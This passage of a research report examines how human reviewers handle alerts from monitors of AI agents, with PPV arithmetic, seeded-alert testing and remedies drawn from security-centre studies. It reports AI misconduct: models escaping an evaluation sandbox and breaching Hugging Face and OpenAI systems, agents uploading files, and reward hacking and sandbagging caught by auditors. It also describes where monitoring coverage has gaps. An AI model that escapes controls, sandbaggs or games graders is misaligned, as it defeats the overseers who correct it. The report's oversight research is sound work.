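AI companies test the monitors that watch their own agents by creating transcripts of simulated attacks and counting how many the monitors flag. Public reports of these tests have not covered how human reviewers respond to the flags, so outsiders can't tell whether reviewers discount them.

### From the monitor to a person

The monitor is usually another AI model. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it was monitoring 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents. The monitor, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything the agent had seen and done, including its written reasoning. More severe cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. Some flags were for agents that had tried to upload files to the public internet, but OpenAI had not found any sabotage or scheming.

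By autumn, a flag had to pass through more stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) lists four automated layers before the human response. The first is a set of activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal numerical state rather than its words. The other three are, in order, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

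SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes how a similar system works during research. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anomalies to automated investigators, which search the model's reasoning and tool use for data theft, unauthorised access, destructive behaviour and attempts to bypass safeguards. A high-priority alert immediately pages security and research staff. If they can't prove within 30 minutes that it is false, they must pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% of the computing power that goes into running the monitored models.

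In March, a serious case took 30 minutes to reach a reviewer, but under the newer rule, staff have 30 minutes to clear the alert, and the agent's work stops unless they do. In an ordinary queue, an agent keeps working whether a reviewer dismisses its flag or never opens it. Under the newer rule, a responder who distrusts the monitor has to declare the alert false for the work to continue.

Suppose a pause wastes $50,000 of computing time and prevents a $5 million loss if the alert is true. Pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alert is true exceeds 1%, so even a responder who is 95% sure it is false should pause. But a researcher whose own experiment would stop may treat 95% as sure enough to keep running it.

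Some responses are automatic. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers safeguards from training to public release. According to a Japanese news report on these measures, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, and training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. For research workloads, OpenAI can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Staff may therefore take about fifty times as long to decide whether to stop a model as it takes to stop it.

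### What the automated layers do to the queue

Each stage changes the share of flags reaching people that are true. The transcript detector in the earlier example raised 98 true flags and 9,999 false ones. Suppose a second stage keeps 90% of the true flags and only 2% of the false ones. The table compares this with a second stage that repeats half of the first stage's mistakes.

| Flags that remain | True | False | PPV |
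|---|---|---|---|
| After the first monitor | 98 | 9,999 | 1% |
| After a second stage that keeps 2% of false flags | 88 | 200 | 31% |
| After a second stage that keeps 50% of false flags | 88 | 5,000 | 1.7% |

A good second stage could greatly affect whether reviewers check flags, since the busiest people in Manzey's chemical plant experiments mostly checked alerts at a PPV of 30% and mostly ignored them at 10%. But the second stage also discards ten true flags, which reviewers can't recover because no person will see them.

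The case in the third row is a real possibility if both stages use similar models to read the same transcript, because the second model may well flag the same harmless behaviour as the first, for the same reason. A company can calculate the combined false-alarm rate by multiplying each layer's rate only if the layers' errors are independent.

### What companies publish about their reviewers

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a fellowship report published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers this system of monitors and reviewers. In offline monitoring, the monitor and the reviewers examine an agent's actions after it has carried them out. The report found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had published anything about such monitoring, and that outsiders could not judge from what they published how well the whole process worked.

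Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag simulated attacks, but later filters can discard a flagged transcript before a person sees it. GovAI found that Anthropic did not report how many of the attacks reached human review. GovAI recommends that companies publish this number and the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate. The second figure would be the most direct public evidence on whether reviewers dismiss true flags.

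The share of attacks that end in escalation is a product:

share escalated = share monitored × share flagged × share that survives the filters × share that reviewers escalate

Suppose a company monitors 99.9% of its traffic, its monitor flags 95% of attacks, 80% of those flags survive the filters, and reviewers escalate 70% of what they see. The whole process catches about 53% of attacks. If the company published only the first two figures, readers would probably assume it catches many more.

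OpenAI reported a different kind of check, in which its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that we learn little from this if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose there are 100 incidents, of which 20 are obvious, and employees report ten of the obvious ones. A monitor that catches all 20 obvious incidents and 16 of the 80 subtle ones would flag every incident that employees reported, but its hit rate would be 36%.

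OpenAI has since described tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the system. These tests can measure discounting only if they also record what the human reviewers decide.

In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. Like reviews of security breaches, these reports cover confirmed cases, so they don't show how many flags reviewers closed or how many of those closures were mistakes.

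OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring systems. These outside groups will have a secure environment on site, which could let them follow test cases through to a reviewer's decision.

Wrongly closed flags could also distort a company's measurements of how its models behave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring of internal deployment among the company's ways of measuring model behavior. If the company counted every closed flag as harmless and its reviewers dismissed true flags, its models would look better behaved than they are.

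### AI auditors and their false alarms

In a study reported in OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, AI models audited the logs of other AI agents. The auditors caught about 98% of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits the way a task is graded instead of doing the task properly, but they missed some subtle cases. They detected 71% to 81% of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), though every example of it was synthetic. They also raised three false alarms for every two real catches.

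That ratio gives a PPV of 40%, much higher than in most of the queues described so far. A reviewer who opened 20 flags would expect to find about eight real cases and would have little reason to distrust the auditor. OpenTools warns of a different problem, that false alarms would overload reviewers at scale. Reading 5,000 flags at ten minutes each would take 833 hours, including 333 hours on true flags.

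The PPV would fall if misbehaviour were rarer. If one log in 50 contained reward hacking, then with a hit rate of 98%, the ratio would imply a false-alarm rate of 3%. The table shows how the same auditor would perform on other sets of logs.

| Logs that contain the problem | False alarms per true flag | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 1.5 | 40% |
| 1 in 500 | 15 | 6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3,060 per 10 true flags | 0.3% |

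Reward hacking may be fairly common in some training runs, while credential theft by an agent should be much rarer. A team that used one auditor for both could have good reason to trust its flags about reward hacking but doubt its flags about theft, so the team should keep a separate record for each type of flag.

### When a longer explanation produces more false flags

The way an agent describes its work may also lead an AI overseer to raise more false flags. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested five language models as overseers. Each model read customer reviews, a request for a restaurant that met several criteria, and an assistant's recommendation, which it then accepted or rejected. Each of the 19 tasks had one version with a correct recommendation and one with a recommendation that broke exactly one criterion. The reviews always included one that exposed the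 error.

The researchers varied only the presentation. Some recommendations came without an explanation, and others came with a four-step summary or a longer walkthrough of every criterion. The most detailed version added a claim to have re-examined one criterion, and this claim was false when the recommendation was wrong. They also varied whether each review was labeled with the restaurant it described.

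Detailed explanations did not make the overseers more likely to accept faulty recommendations. Across 4,551 judgements, the overseers caught 99.3% of errors when there was no explanation and 100% with the most detailed one. In 98% of these catches, they correctly named the criterion that the recommendation had broken.

But the overseers rejected more correct work as the explanations became more detailed. Each step up in detail raised the odds of a wrongful rejection by about 44%, so three steps would roughly triple them. An overseer that wrongly rejected 20% of correct work without an explanation would reject about 43% with the most detailed one. If 5% of the work were flawed, the share of its rejections that were right would fall from 21% to 11%, with no change in the agents' work.

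The worst-affected overseer went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. If it caught every error, a rejection would multiply the odds of a flaw by 1.7 at the 58% rate (100% divided by 58%) and by only 1.04 at the 96% rate. A person who learned to ignore rejections at the 96% rate would be discounting them by about the right amount.

Chen and colleagues interpret the rise in false alarms as a stricter standard for approval rather than a loss of ability. The evidence for this is limited. A stricter standard should also raise the hit rate, but the overseers caught nearly every error from the start, so it had almost no room to rise. Some overseers may also have become worse at telling good work from bad.

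When the reviews had no labels, about 60% of the wrongful rejections included the complaint that it was unclear which restaurant a piece of evidence described. Adding labels removed that complaint and sharply reduced wrongful rejections, but some overseers still rejected more correct work when the explanation was longer. This happened mainly with the three open-weight models and barely at all with the two Claude Opus models, so a company that uses frontier models as overseers might see little of it. Restaurant recommendations with one visible error are also much simpler than an agent's transcript.

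These results concern AI overseers and don't show how people respond to long explanations. They matter to human reviewers because a change in how agents write could fill the review queue with false alarms. Reviewers would see a smaller share of flags prove correct and might blame the monitor, the agents or both.

### Flags that nobody can mark true or false

A detector can follow its rule correctly and still give a misleading label. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) studied this with agents that used a calculator to solve arithmetic problems. They made the calculator return a wrong value 15% of the time. They always knew the right answer, the number the agent had received and the number it used next.

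One detector recorded that an agent had checked the calculator's output if the agent repeated a calculation. In one transcript, the calculator gave 5 for 2 × 3 and the agent carried on with 6. The detector recorded no check, which was correct under its rule, but someone reading only that label could conclude that the agent had missed the error. An agent stuck in a loop could cause the opposite mistake, because its repeated calculations would look like checks.

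Human reviewers often disagreed with this detector. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.29:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If chance alone would produce 70% agreement, a kappa of 0.29 means that people and the detector agreed on about 79% of cases, only about 9 percentage points more than chance.

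Flags about an agent's intentions are harder to settle than this arithmetic, where the right answer is known. In one case OpenAI described in March, a user (apparently an automated script) had asked a model for the time hundreds of times. The model began to reply with its own instructions, including a command to delete a folder of security keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt to manipulate the user. Some outside readers thought the model was trying to make the prompts stop.

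Everyone had the same transcript and agreed on what the model had written. If a reviewer had closed the flag as harmless confusion, later events would probably not have shown whether that was right. Adeniji and colleagues recommend keeping the automatic label together with its evidence and any human correction. A review team that did this could at least find the cases where people and the monitor disagreed, and ask someone else to read them.

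### An unmonitored test and a flag that staff believed

An incident can go badly even when nobody has discounted an alert. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to target it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that this happened during internal cybersecurity evaluations, which ran with reduced safeguards so that staff could test the models' full hacking ability. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

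OpenAI's monitoring reportedly did not cover the evaluation. If so, reviewers had no flag from it to dismiss, so the first term in the product above was zero and more attentive reviewers would not have helped. SecurityWeek reports that monitoring has since become mandatory for models at OpenAI's Sol capability tier or above, in all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that involve tools. This change is consistent with a gap in coverage.

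In the Tumbler Ridge case, by contrast, people did review the flag. OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT account in 2025 over content about violence, and the company banned it. OpenAI says its staff considered telling the Canadian police but judged that the activity did not meet the company's threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. In February 2026, the person behind the account carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

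The ban shows that staff took the flag seriously, but they apparently doubted that it pointed to an attack. A flag has one PPV for rule violations and another for attacks. Suppose a company bans 1,000 accounts for violent content. 950 of them did break the rules, and one of the 1,000 owners is going to attack someone. The flags have a PPV of 95% for violations and 0.1% for attacks.

Whether 0.1% is enough to call the police depends on the harm a call could prevent and the harm needless calls would do. A company can set the threshold for calling badly even if its staff weigh every flag correctly. The false gun alert in Baltimore County shows that reports to the police can endanger innocent people.

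Discounting could still have played a part in Tumbler Ridge. Staff who had seen hundreds of violent conversations lead to nothing might have judged the risk to be lower than that record justified. Testing this would require comparing their risk estimates with what the owners of similar accounts went on to do, which a company seldom learns.

### How far the earlier evidence applies

Direct measurements of people who review flags about AI are scarce, so what follows is inference from other fields.

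The findings about time and checking probably transfer best. People in the chemical plant experiments investigated poor alerts if they could do so in a few seconds, and ignored more of them when they had too much else to do. An agent's transcript may take an hour to read, so reviewers should be at least as tempted to skip it. An automated investigator can save them time by summarizing the transcript, but a reviewer who reads only the summary isn't checking the evidence independently. Kunar's participants did better when they searched a mammogram before seeing the software's boxes. Reviewers might similarly benefit from reading part of the transcript before the investigator's conclusion, though none of the studies described here tested this with transcripts.

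The evidence on rare problems is harder to apply. If the automated layers work well, perhaps a third of the flags that reach people will be true, and the laboratory results at that PPV are fairly reassuring. But most true flags may be minor. Suppose reviewers confirm 300 flags in a year, 299 for agents that worked around a restriction to finish a task and one for an agent that sabotaged an experiment. The reviewers would have no reason to distrust the monitor, but they could still come to expect that a true flag won't matter much. We can't estimate the strength of this effect from most of the earlier experiments, because they did not vary the severity of true alerts.

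Frequent changes to the monitor probably make discounting harder to correct. Suppose a reviewer opens 40 flags a month with a PPV of 5%, and an update doubles the PPV to 10%. The reviewer would then find an average of four true flags a month instead of two. But they would have a 22% chance of finding two or fewer in the first month, which would look like no improvement. If another update arrives the next month, the reviewer may never learn how good the previous version was. They could also keep trusting or distrusting the monitor because of a version that is no longer in use. The agents change as well, so the PPV can change even if the monitor stays the same.

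Accuracy feedback will probably help less than it did in the laboratory, because people who review flags about AI systems can't always find out quickly and with certainty whether a flag was correct. When the only available answer is a colleague's opinion, reviewers may learn to agree with the colleague. Test cases with known answers avoid this problem if they resemble real cases.

Most of the earlier studies have no close equivalent to the reviewers' own stake in the result. The students and nurses had not built the systems that alerted them. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's high-priority alerts page research teams as well as security staff, so some responders may have helped to build the monitor or the model it watches. Someone who built the monitor may know which of its flags are usually spurious, and so discount them more accurately than a newcomer would. Someone who trained the model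 may know the model just as well but have a reason to find an innocent explanation, especially with a 30-minute limit and their own work about to stop. A company could check for this by comparing how often people clear flags about their own projects with how often they clear similar flags about other people's.

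## Measuring and reducing the dismissal of correct flags

A team's records seldom show whether reviewers are dismissing correct flags, because nobody finds out which closed alerts were true. The team can check by adding its own true alerts to the queue, or by asking someone to re-read a random sample of closed alerts. Both methods can also show whether a remedy works.

### Seeded alerts

A seeded alert is a test case with a known answer, placed in the queue among the real alerts. An AI company could stage one by having an agent log in to a test machine using a password from a private file, then sending the transcript through the monitor. A reviewer who closes the resulting flag has dismissed a correct alert.

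The share of seeded alerts that reviewers escalate is their hit rate, but it doesn't show why they missed the rest. To test for discounting, the team has to randomly vary how many false alarms reviewers see before a seeded alert. Weibull and colleagues made a similar comparison with drivers. Everyone's third warning was true, but some drivers had already received false ones. A review team could draw its false alarms from old cases that investigators have confirmed as harmless. One reviewer might see 40 false alarms before a seeded alert, while another sees 10 false alarms and 30 true but minor alerts. Both have read 40 alerts, so volume can't explain a difference between them. Reviewers also need to learn which alerts were false before the seeded alert arrives, because errors they don't know about can't make them discount it.

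Ordinary records are a poor substitute for random assignment because the days with the most false alarms are often the busiest. Reviewers may miss more true alerts on those days simply because they are rushed.

The team should compare response times as well as escalations. The share of seeded alerts that reviewers open within, say, 30 minutes is a better measure than the average response time, which would leave out alerts that nobody opened.

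### A model of escalation

The team can estimate the effect of false alarms with a logistic regression, in which p is the probability that a reviewer escalates a true alert:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = a + b × recent false alarms + controls for workload, time on shift and difficulty

The left-hand side is the log-odds of escalation. Suppose reviewers who have seen no recent false alarms escalate 95% of seeded alerts when the controls are at their average values. The odds are 19 to 1, so a is ln(19), or 2.94. If b is −0.03, each false alarm lowers the odds by about 3%. After 40 false alarms, the log-odds are 1.74, so reviewers escalate 85% of seeded alerts.

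A negative b indicates discounting, although it could also mean that reviewers have become worse at recognising trouble. Seeding harmless cases helps tell these apart, because only discounting should make reviewers escalate fewer of those too. Each reviewer should also have their own value of a, because some escalate more readily than others.

The decision rule, which compares the expected loss with the cost of a check, shows whether the discounting is excessive. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 alerts were true and checking was worthwhile at a PPV above 2.5%. Another 40 false alarms lower the estimated PPV only from 5% to 4.8%, so reviewers should respond to the next alert as before, and a drop in their response rate from 95% to 85% is excessive. If a single detection rule had produced 400 false alarms in a row, closing its next alert without a check would be reasonable, because a rule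 with a PPV of 2.5% would produce such a run only about once in 25,000 times.

### How many tests are enough

If reviewers escalate 54 of 60 seeded alerts, their hit rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 96%. This is precise enough to rule out that the team dismisses half of its true alerts, but not to detect moderate discounting. If reviewers escalate 54 of 60 after few false alarms and 48 of 60 after many, the hit rate drops by 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 23-point drop to a 3-point rise. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of that size, the team would need about 200 seeded alerts in each condition, and more if only a few reviewers made all the decisions, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

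Seeding can also change how reviewers behave, because people search harder when targets are more common. If 10 of 1,000 alerts are true, adding 60 seeded ones raises the share of true alerts from 1% to 6.6%, so the team's hit rate on seeded alerts would probably be higher than its usual hit rate. Adding five per 1,000 raises the share only to 1.5%, but the team would then need 12,000 ordinary alerts to complete 60 tests. A team that wants to improve detection rather than measure it may prefer to seed more alerts, especially if reviewers are told after each decision whether they were right.

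Reviewers may also recognise the tests. For example, an attack from a network address with no earlier activity could look staged to an analyst who checks the address. The team can ask reviewers afterwards to guess which alerts were seeded. If they can't do better than chance, recognition probably doesn't explain a high hit rate. Someone who isn't reviewing alerts also has to know about each test, to stop the response before anyone shuts down a customer's agent or calls the police.

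### Test attacks in a security centre

In *SAIBERSOC* (2020), Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues describe free software for planting test attacks in security operations centres. They borrowed the principle from LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory, which also has to detect rare events without knowing when a real one has occurred. The software combines recordings of the stages of an attack, changes the network addresses to match the centre's network and replays the result to the centre's sensors. It can then compare the analysts' reports with the known attacker and victim.

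To test the method, the researchers had 124 students in 63 groups look for two attacks hidden in traffic recorded at their university. One attack imitated the Mirai botnet and raised several high-priority alerts. The other exploited the Exim mail server and raised only one. Some groups, chosen at random, saw alerts from all of the detector's default rules. For the rest, the researchers switched off the 14% of rules that reported things this university did not police, such as chat software. All groups saw the same alerts about the two attacks.

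| | All default rules | 14% of rules switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 32 | 31 |
| Reported the Mirai attack | 10 (31%) | 12 (39%) |
| Reported the Exim attack | 9 (28%) | 17 (55%) |
| Reports about anything else | 54 | 60 |

The difference was statistically significant for Exim (p = 0.03, apparently in a one-sided test) but not for Mirai. Irrelevant alerts therefore seem to have hidden the Exim attack, which raised a single alert. Groups that found the Exim attack were about equally good at identifying how it worked, whichever rules they had.

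Discounting probably doesn't explain this result. The students had only a 15-minute warm-up in which to learn to distrust the detector, and all of them used the full set of rules during it. Rosso and colleagues suggest that the extra alerts overwhelmed the students or left them no time for a second attack. The students also knew that at least one attack was coming and earned exam credit for identifying an attacker. Working analysts have neither advantage, so their hit rates could fall further in a noisy queue.

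### Re-reading closed alerts

Blind re-review tests a team on real alerts, so reviewers have nothing artificial to recognise. Someone draws a random sample of closed alerts, removes the first reviewer's decision and notes, and mixes in some escalated alerts so that the second reviewer can't assume every case was closed. The second reviewer should be experienced and have enough time to read each case in full.

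Suppose a team has escalated 60 true alerts and closed 9,000 alerts. A second reader examines 300 of the closed alerts and finds that 3, or 1%, were true. That suggests the team closed about 90 true alerts, so it escalated about 60 of 150 true alerts, a hit rate of 40%. But the estimate is very rough because it rests on only 3 alerts, and the hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 76%. If the reader examines 1,000 closed alerts and finds 10 true, the range narrows to 27% to 58%. Examining 1,000 alerts takes 100 hours at six minutes each.

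A second reader may share the first reviewer's assumptions. If everyone believes a certain rule is useless, the second reader will dismiss its alerts too. Adding some seeded alerts to the sample shows how many true alerts the second reader misses. Re-review can reveal kinds of trouble that nobody thought to stage, but it can't show whether earlier false alarms caused the mistakes. An AI company that used both methods could publish the results, which outsiders currently lack.

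### Seven possible remedies

Experiments with people have tested the first four remedies in the table. This report's case for the other three is based on arithmetic and records of past alerts.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | What was measured | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | Distrust and overload | Fewer combined misses in a laboratory task | The detector itself misses more |
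| Graded alerts | Distrust of all alerts alike | Fewer needless responses, but no clear fall in misses | People ignore the lower grades |
| Evidence shown with the alert | Distrust when people can't check | Far fewer ignored alerts, unless people were very busy | The evidence leaves out what matters |
| Structured triage | Dismissal on a single clue | A higher hit rate in a study of ten analysts | It may take longer |
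| Grouping of duplicates | Habituation and overload | Alert counts only | A new problem hides in an old group |
| Second reviewer | One person's distrust or lapse | No experiment considered here | Both reviewers make the same mistake |
| Expiry dates on suppression rules | Old distrust built into a rule | Rule histories only | People renew the rules without checking |

### Higher thresholds and graded alerts

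A graded alert shows how likely it is to be true, often by its colour. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared graded alerts with ordinary ones in the simulated chemical plant described earlier. The 44 participants had other work to do and couldn't check the alerts. Each of the three systems flagged 68 of 100 containers, and about 29 of those 68 (43%) were faulty. The first system showed the same red light for every alert. The second split the alerts into 16 red alarms (88% true) and 52 yellow warnings (29% true). The third kept the 16 red alarms but split the 52 warnings into 18 amber (50% true) and 34 yellow (18% true).

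| System | Alerts answered | True alerts answered (estimate) | False alerts answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grade | 38 of 68 | 16 | 22 |
| Two grades | 28 of 68 | 18 | 10 |
| Three grades | 29 of 68 | 20 | 9 |

The estimates assume that people chose at random among alerts of the same grade. People actually made significantly fewer wrong decisions with two grades than with one, and fewer still with three. The improvement came from fewer needless responses, while the number of missed faults did not differ significantly.

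People who saw three grades of alert answered every red alarm but only 1 of the 34 yellow warnings, about six of which were true. This was sensible in the experiment, where people lost two points for either a miss or a needless response. If they had lost ten times as many points for a miss, they should have answered every yellow warning.

Grading can even reduce the share of true alerts that people answer. Wiczorek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the same alerts, where people answered about 70% of single-grade alerts. With two grades, they answered 99% of alarms and 31% of warnings. By the same kind of estimate, the share of true alerts they answered fell from 70% to about 64%.

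A higher threshold may work better than grading alerts. *Do we really need more stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2019) compared two graded alert systems with two single-grade systems, one with a low threshold and the other with a high threshold. The person and the detector together missed the fewest problems when the threshold was high, although the high-threshold detector missed more by itself.

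The figures from the 2014 experiment show how this can happen. At the low threshold, the detector raised 68 alerts and caught 29 of the 30 faulty containers, but people answered only 56% of the alerts and so dealt with about 16 of those containers. With the threshold between yellow and amber, it would raise 34 alerts and catch about 23. People would deal with more faulty containers at this higher threshold if they answered more than about 70% of its alerts. If they would already have answered every alert at the low threshold, raising it would only add about six misses.

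That condition may help explain why *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* gives the opposite advice. In that experiment, alerts with four false alarms for every miss improved accuracy and performance on another task, while detectors prone to misses appeared to hurt performance. The experiment also found no benefit from a third alert level. For AI review, where nobody reads the unflagged transcripts, a team should, before raising the alert threshold, estimate how many true alerts its reviewers now ignore.

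Graded alerts can also make people second-guess a good detector. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested 18 students on luggage images with an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. With the 90% aid, students had a sensitivity (d') of about 2.8 when it gave only "danger" or "safe" messages, but 1.87 when it could also answer "warning" or "possible safe", which was below the aid's own 2.56. Only six students used the 90% aid, so this result is tentative.

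### How to state the likelihood

How an alert states its likelihood of being correct probably matters. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) reviews an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which people relied on an aid more appropriately when they knew its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of its alerts that are true. In Bagheri and Jamieson's experiment, giving people the hit rate, the share of real events the aid detects, did not improve their performance. People also handle counts better than probabilities. When Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave 48 doctors diagnostic problems that required them to work out a PPV, they solved 10% with probabilities and 46% with counts. "Of 100 alerts like this one, 20 were true" is therefore a better label than "hit rate 98%". But Schuler's own experiments suggest that likelihood information has only a modest benefit, since people who had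 it adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster than people who didn't.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose giving analysts a recommendation based on how harmful a missed attack would be compared with a false alarm. They have not yet tested this on people. Instead, they trained two models on public network data and simulated analysts with fixed rules. One simulated analyst escalates an alert if the model's probability of an attack is at least 70%. Another uses a threshold of about 9%, which is right if a missed attack is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, and also escalates the cases the model finds most uncertain. With one of the models, the second analyst missed 77 attacks, compared with 27,509 for the first, but raised 18,007 false alarms, compared with 7,681.

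Most of that improvement is unsurprising, since a rule that escalates at 9% will catch more attacks than one that escalates only at 70%. The simulation can't show whether analysts would follow the recommendation. At ten minutes each, the additional false alarms would take about 1,700 hours to investigate, and they could lead analysts to distrust the recommendation. Chowdhury and Tanvir have written a protocol for a study with 40 people but left the study to future work.

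### Evidence shown with the alert

The best-supported way to stop people ignoring alerts from a system that is often wrong is to let them check the alerts quickly, as in the chemical plant experiments. Manzey and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bustamante in which checkable evidence helped people tell true alerts from false ones when only 18% of alerts were true. In Schuler's meta-analysis of earlier experiments, people checked more often when the aid was less accurate, so a poor record doesn't have to lead to dismissal if people can check.

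Grading alerts by likelihood may not help much when people can already check them. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey studied graded alerts that people could check and found no advantage over ordinary alerts when checking became more costly.

The pictures in the chemical plant experiments were always accurate, but a short extract from a transcript won't always be. Suppose a monitor shows the reviewer an agent's command to log in to another machine, but not the earlier step in which the agent took the password from a private file. The login may look routine, and the reviewer will close a true alert with more confidence than they would have without the extract. The display should therefore include the surrounding steps and make the full transcript easy to open.

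### Structured triage

Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023), in *'Give Me Structure'*, tested a 13-step procedure that makes analysts gather several kinds of evidence before they decide. In its four stages, the analyst considers whether the alert is relevant, looks for related alerts, examines the affected machine's activity and then looks for signs of a successful attack. The procedure sets no fixed cut-offs, so the analyst still makes the final judgement.

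Ten newly hired analysts at a commercial security centre each classified 80 alerts from a pool of 200. The researchers had used the SAIBERSOC software to inject attacks, which triggered 22 of the 200 alerts. A senior analyst labelled 50 alerts blind, including all 22 from the attacks, and these labels served as the correct answers.

| | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 5 | 5 |
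| Alerts worth escalating: correct decisions | 39 of 44 (89%) | 29 of 44 (66%) |
| Alerts not worth escalating: correct decisions | 53 of 56 (95%) | 53 of 56 (95%) |
| Escalations among the unlabelled alerts | 25 of 300 | 15 of 300 |

The procedure appears to have improved the ability to tell correct flags from false ones, rather than just making escalation more likely. On the labelled alerts, d', which measures this ability, was about 2.8 with the procedure and 2.0 without it.

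The analysts' notes include a rare direct sign of discounting. One true alert was a JA3 alert, which identifies software by how it sets up an encrypted connection. Two analysts without the procedure dismissed it, having seen many false JA3 alerts. An analyst who followed the procedure had the same expectation ("JA3 is never interesting for us") but escalated the alert because of the other evidence. Analysts without the procedure typically dismissed alerts based on a single clue. One closed a true alert because the connection contained fewer than 50 packets, a cut-off that applied to a different kind of attack.

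However, the researchers did not assign analysts to groups at random. The first five hires used the procedure and received additional training, and the next five did neither. Two of the analysts without the procedure did about as well as those with it, while two others caught half of the true alerts or fewer. The published analysis treats the 200 labelled decisions as separate observations and gives p = 0.035. Comparing the ten analysts' hit rates gives p ≈ 0.06.

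The last row of the table, calculated from the published totals, shows that analysts with the procedure also escalated more of the unlabelled alerts. None of these alerts came from the injected attacks, so most were probably harmless, and the procedure may cause more needless escalations than the labelled alerts suggest. Kersten and colleagues also did not measure how long the procedure takes, which matters because a reviewer who spends twice as long on each alert can open only half as many.

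Checking how often the same alert was false in the past could reinforce discounting. If colleagues closed earlier alerts as false without reading them, the record will make the detector look worse than it is. A team that adopts this step should show only the outcomes of alerts that someone investigated.

### Grouping duplicates

Grouping combines repeated alerts about the same event into one case, so reviewers have less to read and fewer identical messages to get used to. At the supercomputing centre described earlier, one attack raised 1,101 alerts, which an analyst could have handled as a single case.

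But grouping can lower the PPV even as it shortens the queue. Suppose 100 of 1,000 alerts are true and all come from one attack, while the 900 false ones have 99 different causes. Grouping them by cause leaves 100 cases, only one of which is true, so the PPV falls from 10% to 1%. Reviewers will have more time for each case but will find real problems less often, so distrust and the rare-target effect could both get worse.

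Grouping alerts can also hide a new problem. If reviewers have already closed a group of alerts about a nightly backup, an attacker who uses the backup account may set off an alert that the software adds to the closed group. The software should reopen a group when something important changes, such as the machine involved or the command the account runs.

### A second reviewer

A second reviewer can catch true alerts that the first dismissed through distrust or a lapse. Suppose 50 of 1,000 alerts are true, and each reviewer escalates 80% of true alerts and 20% of false ones. The first reviewer escalates 40 true alerts and closes 770 alerts, including the other 10 true ones. If the second reviewer reads those 770 and makes mistakes independently of the first, they will find 8 of the 10 and escalate another 152 false alerts.

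At $50 a check, the second reading costs $38,500, or about $4,800 for each additional true alert, not counting the cost of investigating the false ones. That is worthwhile if each true alert prevents a $100,000 loss but not if it prevents a $2,000 one. A team could limit second readings to the types of alert where a miss would do the most harm.

The two reviewers' mistakes may not be independent. If both have learned to ignore the same rule, the second reading adds little. The second reviewer may also defer to the first, so the software should hide the first decision until the second reviewer has made theirs. The procedure also needs to make clear who must act, because an escalated warning can still go unanswered, as happened at Target.

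### Expiry dates on suppression rules

When a suppression rule or exclusion has an expiry date, someone has to decide whether to keep it. Most exclusions in the public SigmaHQ collection stay in force for years, so a yearly expiry date would require maintainers to decide whether to keep many exclusions that they now never reconsider.

Renewing exclusions every year could be a lot of work. SigmaHQ's maintainers have added about 1,338 exclusions that they haven't removed, so they would have to review about 26 a week. They could set short expiry dates for exclusions that an attacker can satisfy with a filename, and longer ones for those that are harder to exploit.

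Before renewing an exclusion, a team could record the alerts the exclusion would have hidden over the past month and read a random sample. If the maintainers renew every exclusion to keep the alert queue short, the expiry date will have no effect.
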